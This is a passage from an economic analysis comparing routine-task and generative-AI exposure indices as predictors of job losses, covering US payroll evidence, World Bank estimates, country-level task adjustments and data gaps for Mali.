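The ranking of occupations is less sensitive. When tasks that need software get half credit, a version of the new index that Mouchel's team also fitted to records of how people use the Claude chatbot has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ratings. Some occupations' scores still change a lot. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, and court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 because they have to be in the room and keep up with people talking. If tasks that need software get no credit, the rank correlation drops to 0.54.

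Dominski and colleagues reach a similar result by rating each generation of AI separately. The average occupation scores about 12 out of 100 for the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT, 27 for chatbots, 36 for models that reason step by step, and 45 for agents. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rises from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. Yet the ranking of occupations barely changes. The increase up to reasoning models and the increase up to agents have a correlation of 0.98 across occupations. The same three language models produced all the ratings, so part of this correlation may reflect how those models rate. Still, it suggests that agents mostly add exposure in occupations already exposed to chatbots.

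*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) argues that any task-by-task score misses what is new about agents. An agent can do much of the coordinating between tasks, such as deciding what a paralegal should research next and when to ask the partner. The need for somebody to do this coordinating is the usual reason for inferring that a paralegal's job would survive software that can do 80% of its tasks. If an agent does much of it, the firm may keep one person to check the work of many agents. This is a good argument, and it applies equally to RTI, which has no term for coordination.

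Gupta and Kumar's own score is less convincing. It multiplies each task's technical feasibility by the chance that an agent can complete it without a handover and by an assumed level of adoption. They project that 93% of the 236 office, sales and healthcare occupations they studied will pass a "moderate risk" score of 0.35 in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Credit analysts, judges and sustainability specialists reach 0.43 to 0.47. If adoption were half what Gupta and Kumar assume, those three would score below 0.24, well short of the threshold. The 93% therefore depends largely on the adoption curve, which they set by hand and did not estimate from job losses.

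Even the choice of language model can change the scores. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, gave nine models the same British tasks and instructions. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, although the models' rankings correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure among three models. An official who must use one of these scores would do better to rank occupations with it than to count workers above a threshold.

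### Jobs in rich countries since 2022

The American evidence shows little overall job loss but fewer young people in exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations with the highest β grew by about 4% from November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. This is a 19% decline in the exposed occupations relative to the others, compared with 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

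Companies mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and their rate of doing so fell at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations. A ministry watching for redundancies would have missed the drop in openings for school leavers.

The result doesn't depend on the choice of generative AI score. With the Felten index or several others, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth falls by 10% to 13%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also classified occupations by whether people who brought their tasks to Claude mainly delegated the work or used the model as a helper. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, one standard deviation more delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth, while use as a helper had no clear relation to employment growth.

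There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive. The most exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. In the national American Community Survey, the equivalent gap for 2022 to 2024 is about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, which overrepresent large firms.

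Dominski and colleagues used the official monthly labour force survey, which covers the whole US workforce, and still found that between early 2023 and early 2026 the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Total employment showed no significant change. They found no such pattern when they applied the same method to the years before generative AI. The decline is larger in the periods ending in 2026 than in those ending in 2025, but they date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026, so at most two quarters of their data can reflect the effects of agents.

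In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours and found that workers' rapid adoption had no detectable effect on either, according to Henseke and colleagues' summary. A comparison of people who already have jobs could miss a fall in hiring. But that can't fully explain the contrast with the American decline, because Dominski and colleagues also cite three 2026 studies of administrative data from Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers. Stronger job protection or different hiring cycles might account for the contrast. Or the American decline may have another cause, such as remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

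Such results can be fragile. In British data, Henseke and colleagues found that new job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of nine models rated the exposure. When they allowed a separate trend for occupations suited to remote work, they instead found a significant increase with seven of the nine ratings. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed by about 2%, but the narrowing began before ChatGPT was released.

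So far, the generative AI scores have predicted the direction of employment changes among young Americans, and the ranking of occupations by those changes, moderately well. They have been a poor guide to how many jobs would disappear. In 2023, about 19% of US workers were in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed according to β, but the share who have lost work is far smaller.

### RTI and the newer scores on the same outcomes

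A fair comparison would put RTI and a generative AI score in the same regression to see which better predicts changes in employment since 2022. No published study appears to have done this. Rai comes closest, but examines wages instead of employment. Higher generative AI scores go with higher pay. Controlling for RTI hardly changes this relationship, but controlling for how cognitive an occupation is reverses it. The two kinds of index therefore contain different information about pay, but this doesn't establish which would have predicted job losses.

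Dominski and colleagues found that most of the American decline among workers under 30 came from office and administrative support, particularly customer service. Programmers and software developers contributed little, although their exposure had risen about as much as anyone's. The decline was also concentrated among young people without a degree. Dominski and colleagues cite similar work by Chandar, who looked only at the most exposed quarter of occupations. Chandar found that, up to early 2025, those with many graduates, such as software development, grew, while those with few, such as customer service, shrank.

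Clerks and customer service workers score high on both RTI and exposure to language models, and they account for most of the losses so far. Software developers score high only on exposure, and their total employment has held up better. This is roughly what a forecaster would expect if both indices were partly right. The pattern could change as agents improve, since many firms may have kept their programmers because earlier models needed so much supervision. It is also weak evidence about machine operators, who have a high RTI but do work that language models mostly can't do, because robots or trade could explain any decline in factory jobs.

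Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible reason for the pattern. They distinguished codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that relied more on tacit knowledge. This closely resembles the distinction that Autor, Levy and Murnane borrowed from Polanyi in 2003, except that codified knowledge now includes much of what universities teach. The relationship between codified knowledge and entry-level employment is no longer significant after controlling for the share of graduates, so it may reflect a weak market for new graduates. If it does hold, the idea behind the routine-task index is still more useful than the index's ratings for finger dexterity.

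## Generative AI exposure scored country by country

A ministry in Ghana or Bangladesh can multiply American or Polish exposure scores by the number of workers its country has in each occupation, and the World Bank has done this for most of the world. The World Bank (2026) announced in August that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It also estimated that AI could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries.

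In its 2016 forecast, the Bank estimated that machines could do two-thirds of jobs in developing countries. The new figure is smaller, even though machines have become far more capable, because it measures something different. The 2016 figure averaged the probability of any kind of automation across all occupations, while the new one counts only workers in occupations above a cut-off for exposure to generative AI. Farmers dominated the 2016 total in the poorest countries, but they now count as barely exposed.

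### How the Bank reached 4.5%

The calculation appears in the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is that year's *World Development Report*. The Bank took the four exposure gradients of the ILO–NASK index and treated Gradients 3 and 4 as jobs that AI is more likely to automate, and Gradients 1 and 2 as jobs it is more likely to augment. A country's share of jobs at risk is then

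*A = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ*

where *e* is an occupation's share of employment and *g* is 1 if the occupation is in Gradient 3 or 4, and 0 if it isn't. As in 2016, only *e* differs between countries. A payroll clerk in Malawi has the same *g* as one in Denmark, and Malawi gets a lower total because it has fewer payroll clerks.

Total exposure depends heavily on the cut-off. Gradients 3 and 4 together contain about 8% of the world's workers, more than twice as many as Gradient 4 alone. The Bank acknowledges that exposure would be considerably higher if it counted every occupation above the median score.

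In the report's foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, writes that less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies are susceptible to AI automation, compared with more than a third in high-income economies. The first figure is consistent with the report's 4.5%, but the second is far above its 14.2%. Gill's figure for rich countries probably includes jobs that AI would augment. The Bank's percentages for automation and augmentation in those countries add up to 32.9%, and the ILO's estimate of total exposure there in 2025 was 34%. If so, the foreword exaggerates the gap by comparing automation alone in poorer countries with automation and augmentation combined in richer ones. The combined figure for developing countries is 20.7%.

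Even the 4.5% average is too high for the poorest countries, because it includes upper-middle-income economies with many offices. The Bank took its exposure estimates from *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), which finds that less than 3% of women and less than 3% of men in low-income countries work in Gradients 3 and 4, compared with 17% of women and about 11% of men in high-income countries.

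The gap between countries is much smaller among graduates. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 32.5% of employed graduates in low-income countries are in one of the four gradients, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries. The low national average is therefore misleadingly reassuring for a ministry deciding which university courses to fund. However, the graduate estimates use the same fixed scores, so the low-income figure would be too high if a Malawian accountant's work is harder for AI to do than a Danish accountant's.

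### Who is online

Most people reach generative AI through the internet, so Gmyrek and colleagues divided exposed workers into those with and without internet access. They had survey answers about access for 32 countries. For another 18, they used a model to predict it from each worker's age, education, occupation and industry, along with national statistics such as electricity supply. The model classified 83% of people correctly where they could check it. A shop assistant with a predicted 30% chance of access counted as 0.3 of a connected worker and 0.7 of an unconnected one.

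Counting only workers with internet access greatly reduces exposure in some countries. In Mali, 12% of jobs are in an exposed occupation, but only a tenth of those workers have internet access, which leaves 1.2% of all workers both exposed and connected. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers are exposed and all of them are connected. Among shop assistants alone, nearly all have internet access in Poland, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

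Workers whom AI might help are more likely to be offline than those it might replace. Across the countries studied, 441.8 million workers have jobs in the two gradients associated with augmentation, and 66.9 million of them, or 15%, lack internet access. The true number is probably higher, because many low-income countries have no suitable data. The few workers at risk of automation in poor countries tend to be educated office staff in towns. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% are in Gradients 3 and 4, and 72% of those have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption from generative AI sooner than the productivity gains.

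The conclusion about gains is better supported than the one about losses. The Latin American and West African surveys record whether a household has internet access, and the data for the richer countries come from questions about people's use of devices outside work. These measures are a reasonable guide to whether a shopkeeper can ask a chatbot for advice, but a much weaker guide to whether an employer can replace a clerk, which depends on the employer's records and software. The adjustment counts a clerk in Bamako who has a smartphone as connected, and so as quickly replaceable, even if she spends all day writing in a paper ledger.

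The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a typist with no internet at home may work for a firm that does all its business online. To correct a forecast of job losses, a ministry would need to know which workplaces have digital records, but household surveys seldom collect this information.

Gmyrek and colleagues also describe a loss that counts of existing jobs cannot measure. As today's rich countries developed, they created many clerical jobs, which brought many women into paid work and gave young people a first job. If AI does this work from the start, poorer countries may never create those jobs, a possibility the researchers call a "white-collar bypass". The loss would be serious in a country such as Kenya, where the World Bank reports that information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

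Suppose a country has 20,000 clerks and would have 50,000 by 2040 without AI. If AI keeps the number at 20,000, the country will have 30,000 fewer clerical jobs than without AI, although nobody has been dismissed. An exposure score applied to the current census could never forecast a loss of more than 20,000.

### The same job title, different tasks

The internet adjustment still assumes that a Ghanaian accountant and a Polish one do the same things at work. Gmyrek and colleagues relaxed this assumption using the PIAAC and STEP surveys for 46 countries. They fitted one equation to all of them:

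*exposure = β + f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(non-routine analytical) + f₄(non-routine interpersonal) + ε*

Exposure here is the fixed ILO–NASK score, the same for an occupation everywhere, while the four task measures vary between countries. Each *f* is a curve that the data determine. The equation shows which mixtures of tasks usually go with a high score. The researchers then replaced each occupation's fixed score with the one that the equation predicts from local tasks. For example, accountants might have a fixed score of 0.60, but if jobs with the tasks that accountants do in Ghana usually score 0.45, then 0.45 becomes the Ghanaian score. (These scores are invented.)

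The adjustment widens the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fall well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rise. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that fixed scores overstate exposure in poorer countries, where people in the same occupations do less non-routine analytical work.

The direction is probably right, but the evidence is thinner than four task measures suggest. The method of connecting the two surveys, adopted from Caunedo, Keller and Shin, predicts every task score in the STEP countries from answers about computers. In Ghana, therefore, all four terms of the equation depend on how much people used a computer at work when they were interviewed for STEP more than a decade ago. The task and internet adjustments are closely related, so a forecaster who applied both might discount twice for the same lack of technology.

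Gmyrek and colleagues also chose not to sort occupations into new gradients after the adjustment, so there is no corrected version of the 4.5%. The figure is probably too high, but we don't know by how much.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, used the survey answers more directly. They started from the index that Felten, Raj and Seamans built from 52 abilities, and kept 35 of them. Using American data, they estimated how strongly each ability goes with answers to 18 survey questions, such as how often a worker uses email, supervises others or solves problems that take half an hour of thought. They could then score any worker who had answered those questions, in any country:

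*exposure = (A₁ŷ₁ + A₂ŷ₂ + … + A₃₅ŷ₃₅) ÷ n*

where *A* is how exposed an ability is to AI, *ŷ* is how much the worker's answers suggest that she uses it, and *n* is the number of abilities relevant to her occupation.

Two of the abilities are memorisation, with an *A* of 0.84, and stamina, with 0.32. A clerk who emails all day might have a *ŷ* of 4 for memorisation and 1 for stamina, which would give an exposure of 1.84 if these were the only two abilities. A clerk who carries files between offices might have 2.5 and 2, which would give 1.37. A fixed index would give both clerks the same score.

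The new score reproduces the original American ranking well, with a correlation of 0.91 across broad occupations. But the survey questions are crude proxies for some abilities. The same three questions, about giving presentations, planning one's own activities and using email, are used to measure memorisation, written comprehension and oral expression. The score may therefore measure how closely someone's work resembles a modern desk job more than what a language model could do for them.

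Lewandowski and colleagues have survey data for 53 countries and predict scores for another 55. Workers in low-income countries score about 0.8 US standard deviations below those in high-income countries. Differences in tasks explain roughly 78% of the variation between countries, and the mix of occupations explains the other 22%. If so, the Bank's method misses most of that variation, because it lets only the mix of occupations vary.

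The 78% figure needs careful interpretation because the survey sample excludes farmers. As in the studies of routine work, including them would probably make the mix of occupations look more important. In a country where most people farm, average exposure must be low largely because there are few office jobs.

Lewandowski and colleagues identify the use of information technology as the largest influence on exposure, accounting for 24% to 45% of the variation depending on how they measure it. Workers' education and literacy account for 17%. Exposure rose within occupations in high-income countries between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, so scores based on older surveys may now be too low.

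### Opposite answers from the same surveys

These AI scores suggest that workers in low- and middle-income countries face less risk from automation than workers in the United States. The survey-based version of the routine-task index suggests the opposite, since these countries score higher on it than the United States does.

RTI and the AI exposure score disagree because they contain much of the same information with opposite signs. Fifteen of the 18 questions behind the AI score are about the routine and non-routine tasks that Lewandowski had studied before. If a Ghanaian office worker never gives presentations, writes no code and seldom meets a problem that needs much thought, those answers raise her RTI and tend to lower her AI exposure.

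Neither sign is obviously right for agents. The worker's AI score is low because she does little of the analysis and writing that language models excel at. But if she mostly copies figures from receipts into a spreadsheet, an agent could take over nearly the whole job. A colleague's analytical tasks raise his exposure, but they may also be the reason the firm would keep him. Gmyrek and colleagues find that, across countries with detailed data, analytical and interpersonal work is most common in the middle gradients and less common in Gradient 4, where automation is most likely. Taking analytical tasks out of an accountant's job can therefore lower her predicted exposure while making the job more like a clerk's.

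A better forecast would score separately how much of a job AI could do and how much would remain for a person. The ILO–NASK gradients are meant to do this by using the variation in exposure between tasks as well as the average, but the task adjustment changes only the average.

### Task ratings by a language model

The surveys show what people do at work but not whether local firms could automate it. To address this, Garg and colleagues' *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to rate American tasks under each country's conditions. The model also assessed how technology could save labour, whether it would replace or help the worker, and whether AI was essential. The Atlas covers other forms of automation, including industrial robots and ordinary software.

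The scores differ in what they allow to vary between countries.

| Score | What varies between countries | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Number of workers in each occupation | Employment statistics |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, internet adjustment | Also whether workers have internet access | Household surveys and predictions from them |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, task adjustment | Also the tasks within an occupation | Skills surveys, mainly through computer use in poorer countries |
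| Lewandowski and colleagues | Tasks and skills of individual workers, and the mix of occupations | Skills surveys and predictions from them |
| Garg and colleagues | Whether a given task is worth automating locally | A language model's judgement |

The share of tasks that the Atlas rates as exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Garg and colleagues also compared each country's ranking of occupations with the American one to see whether local conditions change the order. The median rank correlation is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. For comparison, in a list of five occupations, swapping one neighbouring pair gives a correlation of 0.9, and swapping two separate neighbouring pairs gives 0.8.

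The American ranking of occupations by exposure seems to be a tolerable first guess even for a poor country, and a much better guide than the American level of exposure. Only 7.3% of the variation in the ratings is specific to one occupation in one country. Most of it arises because some occupations are more exposed everywhere and some countries are more exposed in all occupations. Clerical work, for instance, counts as exposed even in low-income countries, whereas business administration and professional jobs become exposed mainly as income rises.

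However, the Atlas correlation of 0.76 probably overstates the similarity. The model rated American task lists for every country, so the comparison misses any differences in what people in the same occupation do. American and local scores for routine work, which allowed tasks to differ, agreed much less in the poorest countries. Much of the Atlas correlation could also come from how easy it is to tell office work from manual labour.

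The ratings also suggest that much of the automation available to poor countries doesn't need AI. Rule-based workflows, such as software that issues an invoice whenever a clerk records a sale, dominate in low-income countries and account for about 40% of exposed tasks in lower-middle-income ones. AI is important in roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries, compared with over 70% in the richest. A score for generative AI alone wouldn't measure the effects of older kinds of software. But an office that is only now automating its invoices could buy an agent that also handles customers' complaints, so its staff might lose routine and non-routine tasks at the same time.

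The Atlas is much less encouraging than the Bank about whether AI will help workers or replace them. According to the Bank, jobs that AI could augment outnumber those it could automate by more than three to one in developing countries. In every country in the Atlas, tasks where technology would only replace labour outnumber those where it would only help. The same is true of tasks that depend on AI in low- and middle-income countries. About half of exposed tasks are in neither group because both outcomes seemed feasible.

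The Bank counts jobs and the Atlas counts tasks, and a job can survive the loss of several tasks, so the two results do not directly conflict. But neither result comes from observing what employers did. The Atlas relies on the model's prediction of typical use in each country. The Bank infers augmentation from a moderate or uneven score, and its message that AI is more likely to assist workers than to replace them depends on that inference.

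### Testing the model's ratings

The Atlas's ratings for a country like South Sudan may reflect only what a language model has learned about poverty there and the low use of technology in poor countries. The ratings would then just restate national income. Asking several models would not solve the problem, because they were trained on much the same material. Garg and colleagues accept that agreement between models can reflect shared errors, so they tested the ratings against data on technology use.

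One test used a World Bank survey of the technology firms use in different parts of their business. The researchers fitted a predictive model to 11 of 12 countries and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each country. Country-specific ratings predicted better than fixed industry scores in 11 of the 12 cases and reduced the typical error by 12.6% overall. This is encouraging, but fixed scores are a weak baseline, because any rating that reflected the difference between rich and poor countries might have beaten them.

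A second test, on firms' use of AI in Europe, had a stronger baseline that already included measures of each country's readiness for AI. Adding the Atlas ratings still improved predictions in 19 of 23 countries, so the ratings seem to contain information beyond general readiness, at least for Europe. No such test exists for AI use in low-income countries, where the ratings differ most from American ones and a ministry would need them most.

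These tests also concern technology use, not employment. A firm that adopts accounting software may dismiss its bookkeeper, or it may keep her and use the software to get its accounts done on time. Better predictions of adoption therefore help with only one of the steps between exposure and job loss.

### Predicted exposure and actual use

AI usage records provide another check on all these scores. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank points out that an internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, though exposure was only about three times as high. Because the counts are based on internet addresses, they may overstate use in rich countries,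 where people own more devices. Even so, the ILO's exposure scores don't predict the size of the gap.

The scores are better at predicting what people use AI for. Garg and colleagues compared their ratings with records of conversations with Claude in 95 countries and found that people tend to use Claude more for an activity in countries where the Atlas rates that activity as more exposed. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure goes with 0.19 standard deviations more use for broad activities, but only about 0.02 for individual tasks. A ministry may therefore find the Atlas helpful for comparing fields of work, but of very little use for predicting whether AI will do a particular task in its country.

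The Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five employees in six developing countries and found that 20% had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria reported rates similar to the American one and well above those in Mexico and Thailand, which are richer countries. Exposure rises with income on average, so a forecaster relying on it would probably have expected more use in Mexico and Thailand than in Kenya and Nigeria.

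In Nigeria, even among firms that keep mainly handwritten records, 21% had adopted some form of AI, mostly chatbots on a phone. But only 10% of firms in the six countries used agents or AI to automate their processes, compared with 24% in the United States. Automation is more relevant to job losses, because a chatbot that the owner consults occasionally is unlikely to replace staff.

Usage records alone can't identify displacement. They don't distinguish a teacher preparing a lesson with ChatGPT from a manager using it to avoid hiring an assistant. The usage may also appear in a different country from the job loss. If a London firm stops sending its data entry to Nairobi because an agent now does it, the usage appears in Britain.

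Job advertisements give more direct evidence of job losses than exposure scores do. A study cited by the Bank followed online postings in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, postings in high-income countries fell for jobs that AI could more easily replace, but the effect elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant. This fits the pattern expected from the AI scores, with richer countries affected first, and counts against using a high national RTI as a warning of early losses from AI. However, low AI adoption outside high-income countries could also explain the result, and online advertisements cover only a small and unusually modern part of hiring in poor countries.

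The average also hides upper-middle-income countries where effects have already appeared. Another study cited by the Bank found that generative AI reduced job postings in China between 2018 and 2024, particularly for entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers in the larger cities. A national exposure score like the Bank's would not have shown that the losses would be concentrated among these workers.

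The Bank expects adoption to matter more than improvements in the technology over the next decade. It projects that AI use in low- and middle-income countries would grow more than tenfold by 2035 if AI spreads as new technologies usually do. It also modelled a breakthrough that lets AI do routine manual work, which would raise the share of jobs exposed in these countries to over half. Today's scores are almost no help in predicting either change. A country's occupations, tasks and exposure score could stay the same while its firms went from hardly using agents to using them every day.

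### How informal workers lose work

Most workers in poorer countries work outside the firms that the Bank surveyed. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Garg and colleagues find less exposed work in more informal economies, but informal workers can lose income even if no machine does their tasks. Exposure scores don't measure that risk because they cover only the tasks that a machine could take over from a worker.

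For example, imagine a town where 400 market traders earn $5 a day each. Ten clerks who earned $15 a day lose their jobs to an agent and become traders. If customers spend no more than before, 410 people now share the $2,000 that used to go to 400, and each earns about $4.88. The clerks' income has fallen by two-thirds. Each of the original traders has lost 12 cents a day, which adds up to about $49, or a third of the town's total loss of $150. (The example assumes that the clerks' employer spends its savings elsewhere.)

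All ten clerks are still working, so a labour force survey without questions on earnings would record no loss. An exposure index could have identified the clerks as being at risk. Neither RTI nor any of the AI scores could have identified the 400 traders, because their own tasks had not changed.

AI can also shift income between informal businesses. In a Kenyan experiment described by the Bank, an AI adviser improved the results of small businesses that were already doing well and worsened those of struggling ones, mainly because the struggling owners followed generic advice that didn't suit them. If the stronger businesses also attract their neighbours' customers, some owners will lose work to a competitor who uses AI better. The experiment didn't track where customers went, so it doesn't establish that this happened.

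Employees without a contract can also lose work without being dismissed. A wholesaler who has always called in two casual workers for the monthly stocktaking may start calling in one. The other may still say he works for the wholesaler, but he has lost a day's pay each month. The effects on unpaid relatives are even harder to count because no payroll records them. If a phone app replaces a shopkeeper's niece who used to keep the accounts, she may gain time for school or lose her only work experience.

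Surveys can detect some of these losses if interviewers return to the same households and ask about hours, earnings and second jobs. Fewer clerks, lower earnings among traders and shorter hours for casual workers would together be much stronger evidence of displacement than a rise in unemployment, because many people in poor countries cannot afford to be unemployed.

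## Low-income countries with little task data

Mali, a low-income country in West Africa, has never taken part in PIAAC or STEP, the surveys that ask people what they do at work. Gmyrek and colleagues still estimate that 12% of its jobs are in occupations exposed to generative AI. Most low-income countries have even less data than Mali, so tracing the source of that 12% gives a fair idea of how reliable such estimates are.

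### From a household survey to a national figure

| Step | What Mali has | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count the workers | A survey of 6,143 households | A sample drawn from areas in the 2009 census |
| Code their occupations | Four-digit codes | The average score of a broader group, where a code is vague |
| Score each occupation | Nothing | Ratings by Polish workers, experts and an AI model |
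| Adjust for local tasks | Nothing | Nothing, so the 12% is unadjusted |
| Adjust for internet access | A question about the household's connection | Access at home stands in for access at work |

The data on workers come from INSTAT's *Enquête Harmonisée sur le Conditions de Vie des Ménages, 2021-2022* (2024), a survey of living conditions by Mali's national statistics office. Interviewers visited 12 households in each sampled area and updated the list of households there, but the selection of areas was based on the 2009 census. Towns that have grown quickly since then may therefore be underrepresented. Insecurity kept interviewers out of seven areas around Timbuktu and Mopti, which INSTAT replaced with other areas.

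Coding can also lose information. In one survey file on the job status of household heads, INSTAT lists 671 middle managers and supervisors and 384 unskilled workers, but no skilled workers or skilled employees, the category where many clerks would belong. Another 1,115 heads have no status listed. Some of them presumably had no job, but the zero seems to result from a coding decision rather than a real absence of skilled workers in Mali. Gmyrek and colleagues used occupation codes, which are a separate variable, so the problem may not affect their figure, but it is still a reason to check the codes before multiplying anything by them.

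The internet adjustment is hard to follow even in the published study. Gmyrek and colleagues report that 1.2% of Malian workers are both exposed and connected. They also write that 26% of workers in the wealthiest households could benefit from AI, while 22% have the necessary access. If 22% of all workers in the richest fifth of households are both exposed and connected, and about a fifth of workers live in those households, then the national share is at least 4.4%. The two results agree only if 22% is the share of *exposed* workers with access, which gives about 1.1% (22% of 26% of a fifth).

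Averages for low-income countries also depend on how researchers fill gaps in the data. Using the same occupation scores, the ILO's global model put total exposure in these countries at 11%, and Gmyrek and colleagues later put it at about 15%. In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) found that 12% of workers in low-income countries were highly exposed. This doesn't confirm the 12% figure for Mali, because they used the Felten index and their own cut-off. The group of countries classed as low-income also changes. Togo, one of the few low-income countries with detailed data, moved up an income group in July 2026, according to UDLAP's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

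### What the task surveys leave out

STEP covers about 15 countries, and most of its interviews took place between 2012 and 2016. Ghana and Kenya are the only African countries in the files that Gmyrek and colleagues used. No STEP country is on their list of low-income countries, and PIAAC covers middle- and high-income countries, so their task adjustment includes no country that is now as poor as Mali. Other researchers use regression to predict scores for such countries, which extends a pattern found mainly in richer ones.

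STEP covers only towns and cities, so in Mali it would leave out the 68% of employed people who, according to INSTAT's report on the latest census, live in the countryside.

On average, 38% of the people STEP interviewed did not answer the questions about reading at work. If 62 of 100 office workers answer and 40 of them say they read reports, the share among those who answered is 65%. The true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the others read reports, to 78%, if all of them do. People who read little at work are probably more likely to skip the questions, in which case the true share is closer to 40%. Using 65% would then make the work look too analytical, which lowers RTI and raises a task-adjusted AI score. Predicting tasks from computer use, as later studies do, avoids the unanswered questions but loses any information the answers would have added.

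A survey may also include very few people in each detailed occupation. Gmyrek and colleagues could match tasks to four-digit occupations in only seven countries, all high-income. They dropped any occupation with fewer than five respondents in a country, which cut the data from 8,850 observations to 4,076.

Five answers per occupation is still very few. If workers in an occupation differ from each other by one standard deviation, the average of five answers has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, slightly wider than the gap of 0.8 that Lewandowski and colleagues found between workers in low-income and high-income countries. For the remaining 39 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues fell back on two-digit occupation groups, which assumes that a finance manager and a human resources manager do the same tasks.

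### Borrowing another country's mix of jobs

Gmyrek and colleagues list 49 countries for which they had individual survey records, but only 26 of them, including Mali, have four-digit occupation codes. Ethiopia's codes stop at three digits, Zimbabwe's at two and Cambodia's at one. Thirteen of the 20 countries that the study counts as low-income, including Niger, Uganda and Mozambique, have no survey on the list. For these, the researchers used two-digit employment tables from the ILO's statistical database.

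They then looked for a "donor", a similar country with four-digit codes. The method, called nearest-neighbour matching, compares countries by their employment in each one-digit occupation, internet use, region, income per person and population, all on a common scale. The usual measure of distance between two countries is

*d = √((z₁ − y₁)² + (z₂ − y₂)² + … + (zₖ − yₖ)²)*

where *z* and *y* are the two countries' values for each characteristic. The country with the smallest *d* becomes the donor. Each detailed occupation has the same exposure score everywhere, so what the donor provides is its *mix* of detailed jobs within each broad group.

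Suppose a country has 15% of its workers in the two-digit group for sales workers. That group contains shop assistants, whom we can count as exposed, and market sellers, whom we can count as unexposed. Exposed jobs in all other groups add up to 5% of employment. The table compares two possible donors using three characteristics. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Country without detailed codes | Donor A | Donor B |
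|---|---|---|---|
| Share of farmers, standardised | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Internet use, standardised | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Income per person, standardised | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Distance | | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Exposed share of sales workers | Unknown | 20% | 80% |
| National exposure | 5% to 20% | 5% + 3% = 8% | 5% + 12% = 17% |

Without a donor, we know only that national exposure is between 5% and 20%. Donor A is the closer match, so the published figure would be 8%. But none of the matching characteristics measures whether people sell from shops or from mats on the pavement. If this country has many shops for its income level, B's 17% could be more accurate.

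This matters because Gmyrek and colleagues find that commerce accounts for the largest share of exposed jobs in low-income countries. The method is also partly circular, because choosing donors by income and internet use helps produce the finding that exposure rises with income.

Researchers could easily test the imputation by hiding Mali's detailed codes, using the method to pick a donor, and checking how close the result comes to 12%. Repeating this for all 26 countries would give a realistic margin of error for the imputed figures.

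Demombynes and colleagues avoided using donors by including only countries with four-digit occupation codes. Their codes distinguish 572 occupations, compared with 49 at two digits and nine at one. They argue that American scores exaggerate exposure in poorer countries most when the occupational groups are broad. Detailed codes reduce this error but can't remove it, because a paediatrician in Bamako has the same code as one in Boston even if their patients and equipment differ.

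### How many clerks does Mali have?

RTI and the AI scores agree on clerks, so a ministry would want to know how many there are. INSTAT's census report gives clerical staff as 1.35% of workers, but that figure comes from an occupation table that covers only 2.88 million of the 6.65 million people the report counts as employed. Women and rural workers are more likely to be missing from the table. Women are 37% of all employed people but only 26% of those in it.

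Mali has about 90,000 clerks if clerks are as common among workers with no recorded occupation as among the rest, and 39,000, or 0.58% of workers, if that group includes none. The lower figure may well be closer, since a farmer's wife who helps in the fields seems more likely to have no recorded occupation than a bank clerk.

A sample survey adds its own error. The standard error of an occupation's share is

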